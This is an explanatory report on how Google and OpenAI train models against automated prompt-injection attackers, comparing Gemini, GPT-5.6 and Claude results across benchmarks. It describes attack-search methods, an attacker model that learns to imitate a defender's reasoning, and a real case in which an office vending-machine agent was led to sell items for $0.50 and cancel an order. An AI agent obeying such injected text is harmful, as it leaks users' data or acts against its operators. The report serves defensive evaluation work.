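Google and OpenAI have both trained commercial models on attacks that their own automated attackers found. Google described its work on Gemini 2.5 in May 2025, and OpenAI described GPT-Red, the attacker it used to train GPT-5.6, in July 2026. Both companies concentrated on prompt injection, where a program can often check whether an attack worked by looking for a specific action, such as an email sent to the attacker. This makes the judge more reliable than in most of the experiments on harmful requests.

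### How Google attacked and retrained Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, gave Gemini simulated conversations that contained private information, such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarize an email or calendar event in which the attacker had planted text. The attack succeeded only if Gemini called a function that passed the private information to the attacker. The attacker didn't know the information in advance, so the same text had to work across many conversations.

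Three search methods produced the attacks. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes a text and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely the defender is to take the action the attacker wants. Beam Search adds random characters to a plain demand and keeps those that make this action more likely. The third method, a version of TAP, scores each failed attempt by how closely the defender's output resembles the desired function call. In every setting, at least one method found a text that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of test conversations. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to find.

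To retrain the model, Shi and colleagues:

1. generated conversations covering many tools, topics and kinds of private information;
2. ran the three searches and gave the successful attacks to a model as examples, from which it wrote thousands of variants;
3. repeated each successful attack with an added warning not to reveal private information, which usually produced a safe answer;
4. used a classifier to keep only answers that carried out the user's original request;
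5. fine-tuned Gemini on the attacks and safe answers, and trained it further by reinforcement learning.

The searches adapt to the defender during an attack, but no attacking model learns from one round to the next. Only the defender trains.

### Old attacks and new ones

Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks they had prepared against Gemini 2.0. On 1,799 prompts, with five tools that the adversarial training had not covered, the success rate fell from 92% against Gemini 2.0 to 18% against Gemini 2.5. They then ran the searches directly against Gemini 2.5. The table shows the percentage of test conversations in which the best text from each search succeeded. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

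| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average of the six figures fell from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but that is the drop in percentage points. The relative reduction is 53%.

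Part of the gap between 18% and 94.6% arises because the first figure is an average over many old attacks, while the second is the result of the single best new one. The second figure is more relevant to security because an outsider can send that best text to thousands of people. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had used only the first test.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the retraining, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. They think Gemini 2.5's greater capability may have offset some of the protection against readable attacks. If so, the table understates the training's effect.

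In the calendar test, a simple warning in the prompt reduced successful attacks much more than retraining did. With the warning, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in only 10.8% of conversations and against Gemini 2.5 in 6.2%. Without it, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.5 94.6% of the time, even though that model had been trained on answers produced with the warning. But the warning suits this test unusually well. Real users sometimes want an agent to share private information, such as a passport number for a flight booking, and Shi and colleagues expect the warning to work less well in more complex situations.

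Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient. Their tests used the same search methods that had supplied the training data, and they say they can't quantify the protection against other methods. They recommend combining the training with safeguards outside the model, such as CaMeL, a system that treats the model as untrusted.

They also report no noticeable loss of general ability, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. That ranking is a poor test for over-refusal in this setting, where the equivalent mistake is ignoring harmless email text that the user wanted the agent to act on.

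### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red, by contrast, is an attacker that learns. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. One episode works as follows:

1. A program picks an ordinary training task, such as answering a question from web pages or editing code, along with a defender and a place for the attack. The attacker may change one tool response, such as the text of an email, or a small set of unprivileged files.
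2. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender delete a folder. It usually also sees the user's latest message and the original content of the place it may edit.
3. The attacker writes a draft and tries it on the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, often with the probabilities of the defender's words, and feedback from judge models. It can then revise the draft and try again, up to a limit.
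4. The attacker submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
5. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, which earns a reward of 0.
6. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

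Because the environments come from ordinary training tasks, OpenAI can expand them whenever it teaches its models something new. The trial queries make the attacker more efficient. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack repeatedly worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

A defender that always refused would lose the reward for finishing the task. In the jailbreak environments, however, the defender's score depends on how far its answer is from a maximally harmful one, so the score by itself doesn't penalize needless refusals. Wallace and colleagues also reject jailbreaks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

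The basic game resembles Self-RedTeam's, but the attacker and defender are separate models, and OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red. The released model therefore doesn't acquire the attacking skill that worried critics of shared weights.

GPT-Red also works outside its training environments. It attacked the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, made by Andon Labs, sets prices and takes orders over Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

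### One defender or many

Wallace and colleagues had often seen self-play collapse when the attacker faced a single defender, so they trained the attacker against many defenders at once. This encouraged it to look for each defender's particular weakness, especially when the defenders resisted different kinds of attack.

A small example shows why this could work. Suppose one trick succeeds 60% of the time against defender A and 10% against defender B, and another trick does the reverse. If the attacker can't tell the two defenders apart and meets them equally often, either trick succeeds 35% of the time, so it loses nothing by using only one. If it can learn which defender it faces by testing drafts before it commits to an attack, keeping both tricks raises its success rate to 60%.

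Wallace and colleagues support this with an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. Many of the attacks that succeeded against one defender failed against the other eight. This shows that the attacks were tailored to the defenders, but it doesn't show how many different attacks the attacker would use on any one of them, since an attacker with one trick per defender would produce the same result. Wallace and colleagues judge variety within a single environment by reading the attacks, and they give no measure like the ones Tava used.

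Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker alone. It became good at beating the defender it trained against, but it did worse against other defenders and was more likely to collapse. This agrees with Liu's results for Self-RedTeam, although Wallace and colleagues give no figures.

When both the attacker and the defender trained, the attacker's success rate rose with each new approach and dipped as the defender learned to resist it. The attacks progressed from simple attempts to override instructions to more complex ones, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. Later attackers beat nearly all versions of the defender more often than earlier attackers did, so there was little sign that the attacker was forgetting what it had learned or cycling through the same attacks. These experiments used a smaller model as the defender and only direct prompt injections.

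### How OpenAI trained and tested GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the production model GPT-5.6 trained on prompt injections that GPT-Red generated after finishing its own training. GPT-Red had become a strong attacker by co-training with defenders in self-play, but GPT-5.6 was not one of those defenders.

To keep the test separate from the training data, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded over repeated trials against a defender. They used the weaker half to train GPT-5.6 and kept the stronger half as a test. They also withheld from training one dataset in each domain, such as web search or function calling, and all of agentic coding, where the model works with files and programming tools.

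During training, GPT-5.6's defence rate rose above 50% on all of these held-out sets and reached 89% on one. This shows progress beyond the training examples, on a harder test than a random sample because the held-out attacks were stronger. But close to half of the attacks in the hardest set may still have worked, although ambiguous tasks and grading errors account for some of the failures. All the attacks came from GPT-Red, so the split only tests whether GPT-5.6 can handle stronger attacks from the attacker it trained against.

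In another test, GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection contest. It could make trial queries and adapt its attacks, so this test is stronger evidence than replaying old attacks. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that these rates are successes divided by queries to the defender. An attacker that fails 24 times and then succeeds scores 4%, even though it has achieved its goal.

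The largest improvement was on attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, where the defence rate rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this class of attack, and an attacker that specialized in it produced the attacks measured here. The result shows that OpenAI largely closed a serious weakness once it knew about it. It doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because the two models are several generations apart.

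OpenAI also reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and that GPT-5.6 did not gain its robustness by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI tested for over-refusal with its own tasks but gives no scores in the announcement.

### Attacks written by people

Wallace and colleagues also replayed the contest's human-written attacks against GPT-5.6. The model withstood all of them except one that the grader had mistakenly counted as a success. Patterns in GPT-Red's attacks can't explain this result, so this is the most independent of OpenAI's tests. The contest also involved people outside OpenAI. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who describe it, come from the security firm Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

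But the people who wrote these attacks had never seen GPT-5.6. The test resembles Google's first one, in which Gemini 2.5 looked much safer than it did when attackers could adapt to it. The attacks also seem fairly weak. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. A model that resists every attack GPT-Red can make would probably resist most of these weaker ones too.

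People did better than automated search in Nasr's contest, where a scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it. The GPT-Red paper instead compares average success rates, so the 13% probably describes a typical human attack rather than what the best human attackers could achieve together. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

### A rival's test

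Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a more demanding comparison, based on prompt-injection tests. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes, and that it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and work on a computer screen. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, and 20.8% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

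By this measure, training on GPT-Red's attacks brought almost no improvement. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so this result doesn't make the whole approach useless. (The precursors were first used for GPT-5.2 according to the paper, and for GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.) But GPT-Red was much stronger than its precursors, and its extra strength seems to have added little protection against these attacks.

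The results for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, are another reason for doubt. The first column below shows OpenAI's results with GPT-Red, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the second shows the results on Anthropic's benchmark.

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, success per attempt | Anthropic's benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
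|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The order is reversed on Anthropic's benchmark. Luna is the safest of the three against GPT-Red but by far the least safe on this benchmark. Attacks on Sol succeed at fairly similar rates in the two tests, with a single attempt succeeding 3.1% of the time on Anthropic's benchmark. A low success rate for GPT-Red is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks from other sources, at least among models trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

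Attacks on Sol succeed 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower actual rate suggests that Sol's weaknesses are concentrated in certain scenarios, where an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed.

Anthropic is a competitor and helped build the benchmark, so its results aren't neutral either. They favour Anthropic's own models, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Still, a general bias against OpenAI would not explain why Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 or why Luna did so much worse than Sol.

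### Jailbreaks and longer conversations

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks through images. The results for GPT-5.6 are consistent with this. OpenAI found that Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did, although it describes that evaluation as provisional.

In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, compared with over 90% for the best systems, and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. SecureBio tested responses to dangerous questions, not resistance to prompt injection, so its result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. It does show that a model can be highly resistant to injected instructions and still comply with many requests it should refuse. The 99% figure is some outside evidence that Sol doesn't over-refuse in biology.

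VentureBeat reported that in an earlier outside test, Promptfoo, which tests the security of AI systems, found that jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of cases at baseline and 78.5% over several turns. GPT-5.2 came well before the finished GPT-Red, so the figures don't apply to current models. But they suggest that developers of dialogue systems should not take single-message results as evidence about whole conversations, as Dinan and colleagues had found with a much simpler classifier.

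### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic also trains against attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. More is publicly known about Anthropic's test results than about how it produces the training attacks. An earlier Anthropic system card has a section on adaptive attackers, with separate results for uses such as coding.

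Results over many attempts have exposed weaknesses that a single-attempt figure would have hidden. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rate of strong attacks on that model as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Those figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic has since replaced, so they can't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5.

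The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be up to about 2%, and this limit applies only to the attackers Anthropic used.

These results show that a company can reach a low attack success rate on a shared benchmark, but not that a loop like GPT-Red's is the way to do it. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, from other changes to the model, or from safeguards around it.

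### Is it a flywheel?

OpenAI says it has begun to create a "flywheel" for safety. The next attacker becomes stronger by training against a more robust model, and it then helps make the next model more robust.

Good evidence supports parts of this cycle. Co-training produced better attackers than training against a frozen defender, and each new production model was harder for GPT-Red to beat. But OpenAI also increased the computation for each generation of attacker and started GPT-Red from its best model at the time. The attackers may have improved mainly for those two reasons, in which case the cycle would need ever more computation to continue. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying only the opponents' robustness while holding computation and the starting model constant.

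The falling success rate may also overstate GPT-5.6's robustness, because GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In Diao's table, each new defender resisted the previous round's attacker fairly well but lost more than half the time to the attacker from its own round, which had trained one step further. The gap may be smaller for OpenAI because GPT-Red can adapt by querying its opponent, which Diao's attackers could not do. Measuring it would require continuing to train GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and also training a new attacker that had no part in the loop.

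There is some evidence that OpenAI repeated the loop for its next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company continued to scale up the GPT-Red approach, and reports that the defence rate against indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts failures by a factor of about 18. But the gain may not carry over to attacks from other sources, because the score comes from the GPT-Red evaluations introduced with GPT-5.6, which had already ranked Luna above Sol.

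OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra come closer to what the claim requires. In the fixed tests, an attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts, and OpenAI reports high refusal rates. In a separate test, attackers could respond to the model's answers over several turns. These attackers were also absent from training and quite different from those used in it, and Astra did better against them than earlier models had. OpenAI chose the attackers and ran the tests itself. It also credits robustness training in general, so the improvement can't be attributed to GPT-Red alone.
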